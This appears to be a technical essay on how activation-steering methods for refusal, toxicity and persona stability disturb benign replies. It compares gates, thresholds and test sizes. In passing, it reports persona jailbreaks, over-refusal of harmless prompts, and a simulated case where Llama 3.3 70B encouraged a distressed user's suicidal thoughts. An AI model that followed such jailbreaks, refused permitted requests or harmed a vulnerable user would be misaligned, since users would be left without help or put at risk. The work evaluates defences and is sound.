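When answers have a clear grade, a developer can count verdict flips, the questions on which the grade changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed reporting flips alongside accuracy for compressed models. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the gains from the losses. On N questions with pass/fail grades,

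change in score = (gains − losses)/N.

Gains and losses can therefore cancel out, as they nearly did in Rane's experiment. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports a test that reversed the order of the answer options on 1,700 questions. Jev 1.14 lost 113 right answers and gained 120, so its accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points even though 13.7% of its verdicts flipped between right and wrong. AutoTrust-JEV-9B lost 167 right answers and gained 170. It also changed from one wrong answer to another on 377 questions, and these changes don't count as verdict flips.

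Model updates can produce the same pattern. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1, the same 2,000 questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points. By Cacioli's criterion, the new version did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%.

The criterion is lenient because it applies one estimate of random error to every question. It counts a difference of two correct answers in ten as reliable, but a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly would show at least that much difference between two sets of ten answers about half the time. Some of the reported changes are therefore probably noise. Many were much larger, though, with a median shift of five answers in ten.

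Cacioli also ran both models once with greedy decoding, the usual way to count flips. This method missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed by the repeated test, and 83 of the 329 flips it found were not reliable changes. A single answer can stay right while the chance of getting it right falls from 90% to 60%, so repeated sampling measures change more accurately.

KL divergence is a poor substitute for counting gains and losses. Nikolić and colleagues focused on the compressed versions of two models that were closest to the originals. Versions with a higher KL tended to have more flips, with correlations of 0.94 for one model and 0.55 for the other, but KL was only weakly related to whether the flips were gains or losses. Felicio reports on two ways of compressing Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL on a set of math problems and changed nearly the same share of top tokens. One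 method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

KL can still help find individual questions that a new version is likely to get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested several predictors of these errors on pairs of old and new models. No single predictor worked best for every update. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler math, while KL and related measures helped most often with harder math and code.

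### How many prompts to test

Suppose a developer tests n benign prompts and none of the outputs changes. If the true rate of change were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Zero changes in 300 prompts therefore rules out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, and zero in 3,000 rules out a rate above about 0.1%. An assistant that passes the larger test and answers a million benign prompts a day could still be changing up to 1,000 replies a day. If one output does change in the test, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n.

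This calculation assumes that the prompts are an independent random sample of those the assistant will receive. Three hundred versions of one tax question provide little information about replies to Python questions. Even a random sample can miss rare topics. If an intervention always changes replies to a kind of question that makes up one in 1,000 prompts, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none. Testing a fixed list of behaviors can help. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) does this for a set of 67 behaviors, mapping how steering one affects the others.

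The reference model should also pass the test when compared with itself. Rane's unmodified model would have failed after a restart, so the first step is to use software that makes the arithmetic repeatable.

Estimating a net change in accuracy usually takes more questions. If a share v of verdicts flips across n questions, the 95% margin of error for the net change is roughly 1.96 × √(v/n). For Jev 1.14, the margin is 1.8 percentage points, so the gain of 0.4 points could easily be chance. At Jev 1.14's flip rate, a margin of one point would require about 5,300 questions. If only 2% of verdicts flipped, about 770 would be enough.

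When replies are sampled, using the same random noise for both models can reduce the number of tests needed, because chance then tends to help or hurt both models on the same questions. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to estimate a difference in accuracy this way. The savings were largest for similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones, so the method suits interventions that are meant to change little.

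## Steering vectors designed to disturb less

Developers usually add a steering vector at every token of every reply, so the vector also changes replies that were already acceptable. Newer designs reduce this disturbance by choosing the direction more carefully, steering fewer tokens or neurons, or training the model to tolerate steering. None of these designs, on its own, checks whether a reply needs changing.

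### How a steering vector is made

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, wanted to make Llama-2-chat-7B more cautious about harmful requests. They started with a set of requests that each came with a good reply and a bad one. For "How do I hotwire a car?", the good reply declines and the bad one begins to give instructions. They ran each example through the model and recorded the activations at its last token. At each layer, the average for the good replies minus the average for the bad ones gave the steering vector v. While the model wrote, they replaced each activation h with

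h′ = h + kv,

where k sets the strength. They did this at every token position and in layers 2 to 22 of the model's 32.

Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the good and bad replies have in common, such as their topics, but not other differences between them. If the good replies happen to be shorter and more formal, the vector will push the model towards short, formal replies too.

Even a vector with no such flaws changes benign outputs. This is easiest to see at the last layer, where a matrix W turns the final activation into logits. Adding a vector u there adds (Wu)ᵢ to the logit of token i, which multiplies the odds of token i over token j by

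exp[(Wu)ᵢ − (Wu)ⱼ].

This factor is the same for every prompt. Suppose a vector makes "Sorry" 20 times as likely relative to "Sure" when someone asks for something harmful. It does the same when someone asks about tax, so odds of 1,000 to 1 against "Sorry" become 50 to 1. When a developer steers at an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform the shift, so its effect varies with the prompt, but there is no reason for it to vanish on benign ones.

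Stickland and colleagues measured how much steering degraded a model's answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on topics such as math, coding and roleplay, with GPT-4 grading the answers. The original model scored 6.53. Steering at a strength of 0.5 reduced the score to 6.05, and a strength of 0.75 reduced it to 4.67. They note that a one-point drop is sometimes comparable to halving the computation used to pretrain a model.

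### COAST: rotating around busy directions

Simply adding a steering vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction, and later layers may handle unusually long activations badly. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) presents COAST, a method that keeps the length fixed and searches for the least harmful rotation.

Scale the activation h and the target direction d to length one. COAST chooses the new activation x that minimizes

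(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = α.

The number α sets how closely the new activation must align with the target direction. The matrix Σ determines how heavily movement in each direction is penalized. To derive Σ, let f be the direction of some other feature, such as formality. Steering changes the activation's alignment with f by fᵀ(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all the other features gives the expression above, with Σ equal to the average of ffᵀ.

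Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so COAST instead sets Σ to the average of hhᵀ over activations h recorded on general text. The damage measure becomes the average squared dot product between the shift and these activations. A shift of a given size therefore counts as more damaging when it points in a direction where ordinary activations tend to be large.

In an invented example with three coordinates, the first is the target direction, and ordinary text uses the second heavily (weight 9) and the third lightly (weight 1). The activation (0, 0.6, 0.8) must reach an alignment of 0.6 with the target. Spherical interpolation (Slerp) rotates it straight towards the target and stops at (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). COAST stops at about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), which is farther from the starting point but keeps the heavily used coordinate almost unchanged. Excluding movement along the target direction,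 which is the same for both, the damage is 0.155 for Slerp and 0.065 for COAST. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same answer when the weights are equal.

COAST was compared with plain addition and angular steering on four models, with accuracy measured on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. Steering success was the share of test prompts on which the steered model showed the target behavior. On Gemma-2-9B, plain addition reduced accuracy by 10–20% at a success rate of 30–40%. Angular steering, which rotates activations within one fixed plane, preserved accuracy but had a success rate below 10%. Across the four models, COAST's success rate was up to 30% higher than angular steering's, and its accuracy was up to 20% higher than plain addition's at the same success rate.

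Most of the advantage over plain addition probably comes from keeping the length fixed, since Slerp also keeps it fixed but doesn't use Σ, and it performs almost as well as COAST. Averaged over steering strengths, the two methods' accuracies differed by at most 0.33 points on any model. COAST had the higher success rate on three of the four models, by at most 2.1 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether their damage measure predicts lost accuracy. They steered Qwen2.5-14B with plain addition and with COAST at various strengths, and found that damage and accuracy had a negative correlation stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. A developer could therefore use the measure as a warning sign. But stronger steering tends to both increase damage and reduce accuracy, so a simpler measure of the size of the shift might correlate just as well. The near-tie with Slerp is some reason to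 suspect this.

COAST can also move activations that needed no steering. Nguyen and colleagues describe α as a lower bound on alignment, but the constraint in their formula is an equality. If α is 0.6 and an activation already has an alignment of 0.8, the constraint lowers the alignment to 0.6. Changing dᵀx = α to dᵀx ≥ α would leave this activation unchanged, because it already satisfies the inequality. The methods in the next section, which cap or gate an intervention, use this idea.

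### MISVO: penalizing changes in token probabilities

COAST measures disturbance inside the model. MISVO, the method of Entesari and colleagues, measures it in the next-token probabilities. It adds a vector u to the final activation at each position, which shifts the logits by δ = Wu. If the reference model gives token i a probability of pᵢ, the steered probability is

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(δᵢ) / Σ pⱼ exp(δⱼ).

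Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢδᵢ − log Σ pⱼ exp(δⱼ).

For small shifts, the first term is roughly the mean of δ under p plus its variance, and the logarithm is roughly the mean plus half the variance. The means cancel, which leaves

KL(q‖p) ≈ ½ Var(δ) = ½ uᵀFu, where F = Wᵀ[diag(p) − ppᵀ]W.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to a small step in each direction. A vector that raises every logit equally has zero variance and causes no divergence, because the softmax output stays the same. In the four-token example from the first section, raising the logit of the 64% token by 0.1 causes a divergence of about 0.001 nats, while doing the same to the 2% token causes about a tenth as much. The approximation is accurate only for small steps. If the 2% token's logit rises by 1, the formula gives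 only about half the true divergence.

MISVO tunes a new set of vectors for every prompt. It starts with no steering, samples a batch of replies and scores them with a reward model. It then moves each vector towards the tokens of above-average replies, subtracting a penalty proportional to Fu. After several rounds, it returns the highest-scoring reply from any round. Entesari and colleagues estimate F once, from the first batch, and reuse it throughout.

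They compared several penalties on 100 prompts, using a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 256 sampled replies per prompt. The table shows the best reward from any round, but the KL divergence is for the final vectors, summed over every token of the reference model's replies.

| Method | Best reward | Total length of vectors | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO (Fisher penalty) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
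| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Euclidean penalty, on vector length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Best of 256 unsteered replies | 8.89 | – | – |

The Fisher penalty made the vectors 28% shorter than those from unpenalized steering. In the approximation above, divergence grows with the square of the length, so shorter vectors alone would cut divergence by about half. It fell by 71%, which suggests that the choice of direction helped too. The 0.29 difference in reward is less certain, because it is small for a sample of 100 when scores varied by about three points from prompt to prompt.

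The Euclidean penalty barely changed the model and scored below unsteered sampling. A weaker penalty might have given a better balance, and Entesari and colleagues say their results apply only to the settings they tested. They don't explain why the direct KL penalty did so badly.

Even a divergence of 47.5 nats is large compared with that of best-of-256 sampling. Choosing the best of 256 draws can make a reply at most 256 times as likely as in a single draw, so the divergence from ordinary sampling can't exceed log 256, or about 5.5 nats. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Entesari and colleagues measured theirs on the reference model's text. MISVO's extra 0.71 points of reward came with a much larger shift in the model's probabilities.

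MISVO runs its optimization on every prompt, even when the reference model's reply would have been acceptable. It can keep an unsteered reply only if that reply appears in the first batch and no later reply scores higher. So "minimally invasive" in the paper's title means that the changes are small for the reward gained, not that acceptable replies stay the same.

### Solving for the least disturbing direction

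A developer can sometimes calculate the steering direction that disturbs other outputs least, instead of penalizing directions that disturb them more. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "He is my". A vector that changes male words to female ones should ideally move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend".

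Simply adding a steering vector often disturbs unrelated outputs. When Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B from base verb forms such as "maintain" towards forms such as "maintains", a large share of the probability shifted partway through to the unrelated word "to". Their alternative, dual steering, takes the average of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and moves it along the steering direction. It then finds the activation that produces the new average.

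This activation provably gives the smallest possible KL(p‖q) for a given change in the concept's score. If the model's probabilities also split cleanly into a part for the concept and a part for everything else, it best preserves everything else. Real models satisfy this condition only approximately.

The proof applies to the last layer, but developers usually steer in the middle of the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, carry the Fisher matrix back to earlier layers. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change at a middle layer alters the final activation. The cost of a small step s at the middle layer is then ½ sᵀGs, with G = JᵀFJ. If q is the direction that raises the concept's score fastest, the cheapest step for a given rise is proportional to

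G⁻¹q.

If G were diagonal, this would move each coordinate in proportion to its benefit divided by the disturbance it causes. Adding q itself would be optimal only if every direction caused the same disturbance. In GPT-2 Small, the disturbance varies across directions by a factor of more than a million.

To test this, Wang and colleagues changed verbs to forms such as "runs", "running" and "ran", and compared methods at settings that changed the verb equally. On GPT-2 Small, the typical KL divergence among unrelated words was 1.4 to 6.5 times as high for the five existing methods as for FishBack. On two models with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.8 to 3.6 times as high. Some of this gain came from other parts of their procedure. When they changed only how the procedure weighted directions, treating all of them as equally disruptive, the divergence was 1.3 times as high as FishBack's on GPT-2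 Small and 1.8 and 2.5 times as high on the larger models. The gain disappeared in the larger models' late layers. The test also measures only the next word, so it is unclear how much the method would help with a trait like politeness, which affects a whole reply.

*CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar calculation to individual neurons. It estimates how much each neuron affects the target behavior and how much it affects the model's output on general text. It then scales each neuron's activation up or down in proportion to the first estimate divided by the second, with a limit on the total disturbance. On Qwen3-4B, this reduced the share of prompts that drew toxic text from 19.17% to 1.00% with no loss in average capability. When the target was safety, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 15.50% to 1.75%, and average capability fell by 1.11 points.

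Because Wu and colleagues build the scaling into the model's weights, it applies to every prompt.

### Steering fewer tokens or fewer neurons

Another way to disturb less is to steer only while the model processes the prompt. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, add a vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The model draws on its stored record of the prompt as it generates the reply, so the vector still influences the reply without being added to each new token.

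They trained vectors to make models bring up a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever the question. Then they tested the steered models on tinyGSM8K, a set of 100 grade-school math problems. The table shows the accuracy for one of their two training methods and the effect of simply asking for the concept in the prompt.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
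| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Vector at every token | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Written instruction | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |

Across both training methods, steering every token lowered scores by 68 to 90 points, and steering four prompt tokens lowered them by 18 to 29. Some loss is natural when a model has to mention a bridge in a math solution, but the results with the written instruction show that most of the loss was avoidable.

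Part of the improvement came from weaker steering. These prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and four altered tokens had less influence over the two smaller models. On a two-point scale that combines use of the concept, relevance and fluency, the prompt-only vector scored 0.36 on Gemma-2-2B, and the vector applied at every token scored 0.66. On Qwen2.5-32B, the prompt-only vector did better on both counts, scoring 1.04 against 0.75. The written instruction scored highest on all three models.

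A vector can also be sparse, changing only a few of an activation's numbers. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that steering a whole block of numbers mixes useful changes with harmful ones, because each number promotes a different set of output tokens. They tested this on yes-or-no questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered 70.5% correctly without steering. Steering all 128 numbers in one attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, raised this to 73.7%, and steering a single number raised it to 74.5%. That number was the best of about 32 they tried, so its small lead over the whole head may be luck. However, steering other numbers in the same head made the model worse.

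AUSteer identifies activation values that are consistently higher, or consistently lower, for good examples than for the matching bad ones. It changes at most 100 of them and scales each one instead of adding a constant, so a value near zero on a given prompt barely changes.

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for small groups of neurons that make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without any examples in the prompt. Between 1 and 64 neurons were usually enough, less than 0.1% of those they considered. These groups outperformed dense vectors across 12 tasks in three models. Ernst and colleagues had to tune the neurons together because the best setting for one often depended on the others.

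Both results concern how well steering achieves its target, and neither shows that benign replies change less. A single neuron can serve several unrelated purposes, and a large change to one neuron that affects common tokens could disturb more replies than tiny changes to thousands of neurons. Counting the neurons that steering changes therefore can't replace comparing outputs on benign inputs.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

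Stickland and colleagues took a different approach in 2024. Their method, KL-then-steer, leaves the steering vector alone and changes the model that receives it. At each training step, they make a vector from a few randomly chosen sentence pairs, such as one about crime and one about tennis, and give it a random strength. They add the vector to the model and train the weights to minimize

KL(steered new model ‖ unsteered original)

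on ordinary questions. Some steps use no vector, so that the model also keeps its normal behavior when nobody is steering it.

This training could in principle teach the model to ignore steering on every prompt, but Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Those prompts look very different from the training questions. Which outputs the method preserves therefore depends on the prompts the developer trains on, and a benign request that resembles a harmful one may get little protection.

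At a steering strength of 0.5, the trained model scored 6.43 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.05 for the original model under the same steering and 6.53 without steering. At 0.75, the trained model scored 5.17 and the original 4.67, so training recovered only about a quarter of the loss. The steering was also fairly weak, reducing the success rate of one set of attacks on the trained model from 20.4% to 17.7% at a strength of 0.5.

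Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, train a replacement for a single layer instead. They steer models towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or modification, which also makes the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They train the replacement layer to support the steering while keeping the model's replies to harmful requests close to the original ones. On three sets of requests not used in training, steered Gemma-3-4B complied with 42.5% of requests using its original layer and 14.4% using the replacement. Corrigibility stayed almost as strong.

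Switching off an ordinary steering vector restores the original model exactly. Both methods lose this advantage because training only brings the unsteered model close to the original, so some acceptable replies may change even without steering.

Stickland and colleagues also tried steering the original model, without extra training, only when a separate classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. The classifier labeled every MT-Bench question safe, so the model answered all of them without steering. The trade-off between robustness and MT-Bench score was similar to that of KL-then-steer without a classifier.

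## Steering that acts only when a condition is met

A gate can protect benign inputs completely, because when its test finds nothing to correct, the method adds nothing to the activations and the model computes the same thing as the reference model. Given the same random numbers, it writes the same text. The method's success then depends on how well the gate recognizes the prompts or tokens that need steering. However, some methods described as selective change the model's activations on benign inputs even when their tests work as intended.

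### Checking the prompt once

Conditional Activation Steering, or CAST, uses one vector to detect a kind of prompt and another to change the reply. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) built both vectors from contrasting examples. For the refusal vector, they attached refusals ("Sorry I can't") and compliant openings ("Sure! Let me") to the same instructions and found the direction that best separated the two sets of activations. For the condition vector c, they compared 4,050 synthetic harmful prompts with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests.

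When a prompt arrives, CAST takes the activation h at a chosen layer and computes s, the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c. It then steers with

h′ = h + gαv,

where v is the refusal vector, α is the strength, and g is 1 if s falls on the harmful side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. In a model called Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the check takes place at layer 7, and CAST steers if s is below 0.048. The check happens only once, while the model reads the prompt. If it comes out positive, CAST steers every token of the reply.

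The table shows the percentage of 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that each of seven models refused. Lee and colleagues had not used these prompts to build the vectors.

| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: original | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
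| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

CAST added between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points of harmless refusals, while steering every prompt added 45 to 96. The added refusals slightly undercount the gate's mistakes, because a model can still answer a harmless prompt while the refusal vector is active. If the gate misfires on a share m of harmless prompts, and those prompts are typical, then

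CAST's refusal rate = original rate + m × (always-steered rate − original rate).

Solving for m gives misfire rates from about 0.3% for Qwen 1.5 32B to 7% for Zephyr Beta. The same calculation for harmful prompts suggests that the gate caught 76% to 83% of them in six of the models. (In Qwen 1.5 32B, steering changed the refusal rate too little for a useful estimate.)

The harmful and harmless prompts were probably easy to tell apart, because they came from separate collections that differ in style and topic as well as in harmfulness, and few everyday instructions resemble the request for a realistic prop knife. CAST did worse in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025), which used it to reduce toxic text. The best gates had F1 scores of 70% to 73%. The F1 score combines the share of target prompts that a gate catches with the share of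 its alarms that are correct. On a test with equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts, a gate that always fired would score 67%.

SCANS also classifies the prompt, but it uses the result to choose a direction. It steers the model towards refusal on harmful prompts and away from refusal on harmless ones. This makes sense as a remedy for over-refusal, since a model that refuses harmless requests needs to be steered towards answering them. But SCANS steers the model in both cases, so a tax question that already drew a good answer gets steered even when SCANS classifies it correctly. To avoid this, SCANS would need a third option, no steering, for harmless prompts that the model already handles well.

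### Adjusting the strength at each token

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, or DSAS, replaces the on–off gate with a dial. Let T(h) be the activation that an ordinary steering method would produce from h. DSAS uses

h′ = (1 − g)h + gT(h),

where g comes from a logistic classifier and lies between 0 and 1. Each layer has its own classifier, which computes a new g for every token. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained these classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Nobody had labeled which words made a sentence toxic, so they trained on each sentence's average activation and then applied the classifiers to single tokens.

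A logistic classifier's output never reaches exactly zero. If g is 0.02 for a harmless token, that token still receives 2% of the shift at that layer, so DSAS shrinks the change to benign text but doesn't remove it. In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it an unrelated story opening, "Once upon a time". The original model wrote about an old man with two sons. With plain steering, it wrote about a programming class. With DSAS, it still wrote about an old man, but he had many children. Random sampling may account for some of that difference.

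A second version of DSAS learns the gate and the steering together, with a penalty for changing the average activations on harmless sentences. Some runs of this version replace the logistic function with one that returns exactly zero for any negative score, so the gate can leave a token's activation unchanged.

The next table compares DSAS with other methods on two models. Toxicity is the percentage of toxic replies to provocative prompts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts Wikipedia text, so lower is better. MMLU is a general-knowledge test. "Plain steering" adds the same vector at every token. MERA, an earlier method by Hedström and colleagues, makes the smallest shift that brings a classifier's score below a limit.

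| Method | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B: toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.5% | 14.81 | 53.1% | 29.4% | 10.66 | 74.2% |
| Plain steering | 4.5% | 15.52 | 51.8% | 14.2% | 11.12 | 73.1% |
| Plain steering with DSAS | 3.5% | 14.78 | 51.8% | 9.8% | 11.02 | 73.0% |
| CAST | 14.1% | 14.83 | 53.1% | 11.1% | 11.12 | 74.3% |
| MERA | 4.6% | 14.87 | 52.2% | 15.3% | 11.00 | 72.1% |

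For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest toxicity that kept perplexity within 5% of the original and MMLU within 3%. Every method could therefore do some damage, and the fairest comparison is how much toxicity each removed within these limits. DSAS removed more than plain steering on both models. It preserved MMLU no better at these settings, but it preserved MMLU better when the researchers compared the two methods at equal toxicity.

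CAST had the opposite trade-off on Gemma. It barely changed either benign measure, but it reduced toxicity by only about a quarter because its gate rarely activated. A gate that never activates will always score well on benign tests, so those scores mean little without the results on target prompts.

When the researchers added heavy noise to the training activations, the DSAS classifiers' outputs settled near 0.5, so every token received roughly half-strength steering. They count this as robustness because the method falls back to ordinary steering, but a developer who wants to protect benign replies would prefer it to fall back to no steering. Their paper offers two ways to do this, which are to switch off any layer whose classifier is too inaccurate or to multiply the steering strength by 2A − 1, where A is the classifier's accuracy. That factor is zero for a classifier that does no better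 than a coin flip.

### Making the steering term cancel

AlphaSteer has no explicit test. It adds a term that depends on the activation itself:

h′ = h + λWPh.

The matrix P removes the part of an activation h that lies in the span of the activations on a set of benign prompts. For those prompts Ph is zero, so the added term WPh is zero for any W. AlphaSteer then fits W so that WPh is close to a refusal vector on harmful prompts.

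Suppose activations have three coordinates and the benign prompts in the calibration set use only the first two. P then keeps only the third. If harmful prompts have a value of 0.5 there, W can turn 0.5 into the full refusal vector. Steering is proportional to this value, with no minimum threshold. A benign prompt with a value of 0 therefore gets no steering, but one unlike any in the calibration set might have a value of 0.1 and would get a fifth of the refusal vector.

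Exact cancellation also becomes impossible as the benign set grows. With enough varied prompts, the activations use every direction at least slightly, so removing every direction they use would leave nothing to steer with. AlphaSteer therefore treats the least-used directions as unused, which leaves a small amount of steering on benign prompts.

Selective Steering selects layers rather than inputs, so despite its name it is not a gated method. It steers at the layers where the average activations for two contrasting kinds of example point opposite ways along the steering direction. The developer chooses these layers once, before deployment. This can avoid needless damage at layers where the direction carries little information, but at the chosen layers the method steers a tax question the same way as a request for a bomb recipe.

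### Activation capping

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, designed a gate to keep a model in its usual character. They had models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average activation across roles from the average for ordinary replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The projection onto this axis is high when the model is in its usual helpful character and low when it has taken on another.

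Low projections sometimes accompany dangerous replies. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B grew closer to a distressed user as its projection fell, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same messages with activation capping, the model recognized the signs of serious distress.

Let v be the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and let τ be a threshold. Capping changes h only if v·h is below τ, in which case

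h′ = h + (τ − v·h)v.

Despite its name, the method sets a minimum here, not a maximum. It moves h to the nearest point x that satisfies v·x ≥ τ. To show this, write x = h + av + w, where w is perpendicular to v. The squared distance from h to x is a² + ‖w‖², and the condition becomes v·h + a ≥ τ. Since w adds distance without helping to meet the condition, the nearest point has w = 0. If v·h is already at least τ, a is also zero and h doesn't change. Otherwise, the smallest a that meets the condition is τ − v·h.

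Unlike COAST, capping therefore never pulls an activation back towards the threshold.

"Nearest" here refers to straight-line distance, which ignores how strongly each direction affects the output. A developer could instead measure distance with a matrix G like FishBack's, and the correction would become

(τ − v·h)G⁻¹v / (vᵀG⁻¹v).

This could reduce the disturbance to activations below the threshold, but it would not change which activations move, because that depends only on v and τ.

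MERA and the gate in StTP, one of the two honesty methods from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, follow the same geometry, with a classifier's boundary in place of the floor. They therefore leave an activation unchanged if it is already past its target. But when a method's target lies some way beyond its boundary, an activation just short of the boundary jumps to the target, while a nearly identical one just past the boundary doesn't move. Capping has no such jump, because the correction shrinks to zero as the projection approaches τ.

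To choose τ, Lu and colleagues recorded projections for 912,000 replies, some ordinary and some in character, and tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. They tested capping at every token in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, and layers 56 to 71 of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80.

The target prompts were 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. The share of harmful replies fell by about half in both models, from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama. Lu and colleagues report a reduction of "nearly 60%", while Anthropic, where several of them work, gives "roughly 50%" in its summary.

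They tested for lost capability on 541 instruction-following problems (IFEval), 1,400 general-knowledge questions (MMLU Pro), 1,000 math problems (GSM8k) and 171 tests of emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). They report no loss at the best setting, and slight gains on some benchmarks at some settings. However, they picked the best setting by adding up the percentage changes on all four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. A small loss could also go undetected in samples of this size. If capping changed whether the model's answer was correct on 5% of the math problems, the margin of error for the net change would be about 1.4 percentage points.

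Unchanged scores are the loosest of the three standards for leaving replies alone, and capping is unlikely to meet the strictest because of how τ is chosen. The threshold is set at the 25th percentile, which Lu and colleagues note is roughly the Assistant's average projection. If ordinary replies are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below the threshold. Capping also acts on single tokens, which vary more than whole replies, so it probably raises the projection of some tokens in most long, ordinary replies.

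Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch method that acts only when activations leave their normal range. The formula can work this way, but Lu and colleagues set its floor, τ, at the Assistant's average, so half of the normal range lies below it. Capping therefore makes many changes to benign replies, though most are probably small because the projections of ordinary tokens start close to τ.

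### How gate errors add up

A gate that checks each prompt once and misfires on 1% of benign prompts leaves 99% of benign replies unchanged. A gate that checks every token has many more chances to misfire. If it misfired independently on 1% of tokens, only about 0.7% of 500-token replies would be unchanged. To leave 99% of them unchanged, it could misfire on only about one token in 50,000. Capping eight layers requires eight checks per token, so if those errors were also independent, the gate could misfire on only about one check in 400,000.

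Real misfires are not independent. A gate trained on toxic text is likely to misfire repeatedly in a reply about the history of slurs and never in a reply about Python. Suppose it misfires on 20% of the tokens in one reply out of 20, and never in the others. The overall rate is still 1% of tokens, but 95% of replies are untouched. Since a 1% token-level rate can leave anywhere from 0.7% to 99% of 500-token replies untouched, developers should count the replies in which the gate fired at least once.

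A misfire doesn't always change the text, because a small shift in the logits often leaves the sampled token the same, as the replay method showed. If one misfire in 20 changed a token, about 78% of 500-token replies would keep their original wording at the independent 1% misfire rate. This estimate is a little high, since later tokens depend on the altered activations even when the current token stays the same.

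When CAST misfires, it steers the whole reply at full strength and will often produce a refusal, whereas a capping misfire on one token may do almost nothing. A developer who wants most replies to be identical to the original should prefer a prompt-level gate such as CAST, but one who mainly wants to avoid ruined replies might accept the frequent, tiny corrections that capping makes.

### Thresholds and unfamiliar inputs

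Lee and colleagues choose CAST's layer and threshold by searching for the highest F1 score on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Real traffic is rarely so balanced. A gate that catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly steers 2% of benign ones has an F1 score of 88% on a balanced test. But if only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 prompts the gate steers 80 harmful ones and 1,998 benign ones, about 25 mistakes for each success. A developer in this position should first set an acceptable rate of wrongly steered benign prompts, then measure how many harmful prompts the gate still catches at that rate.

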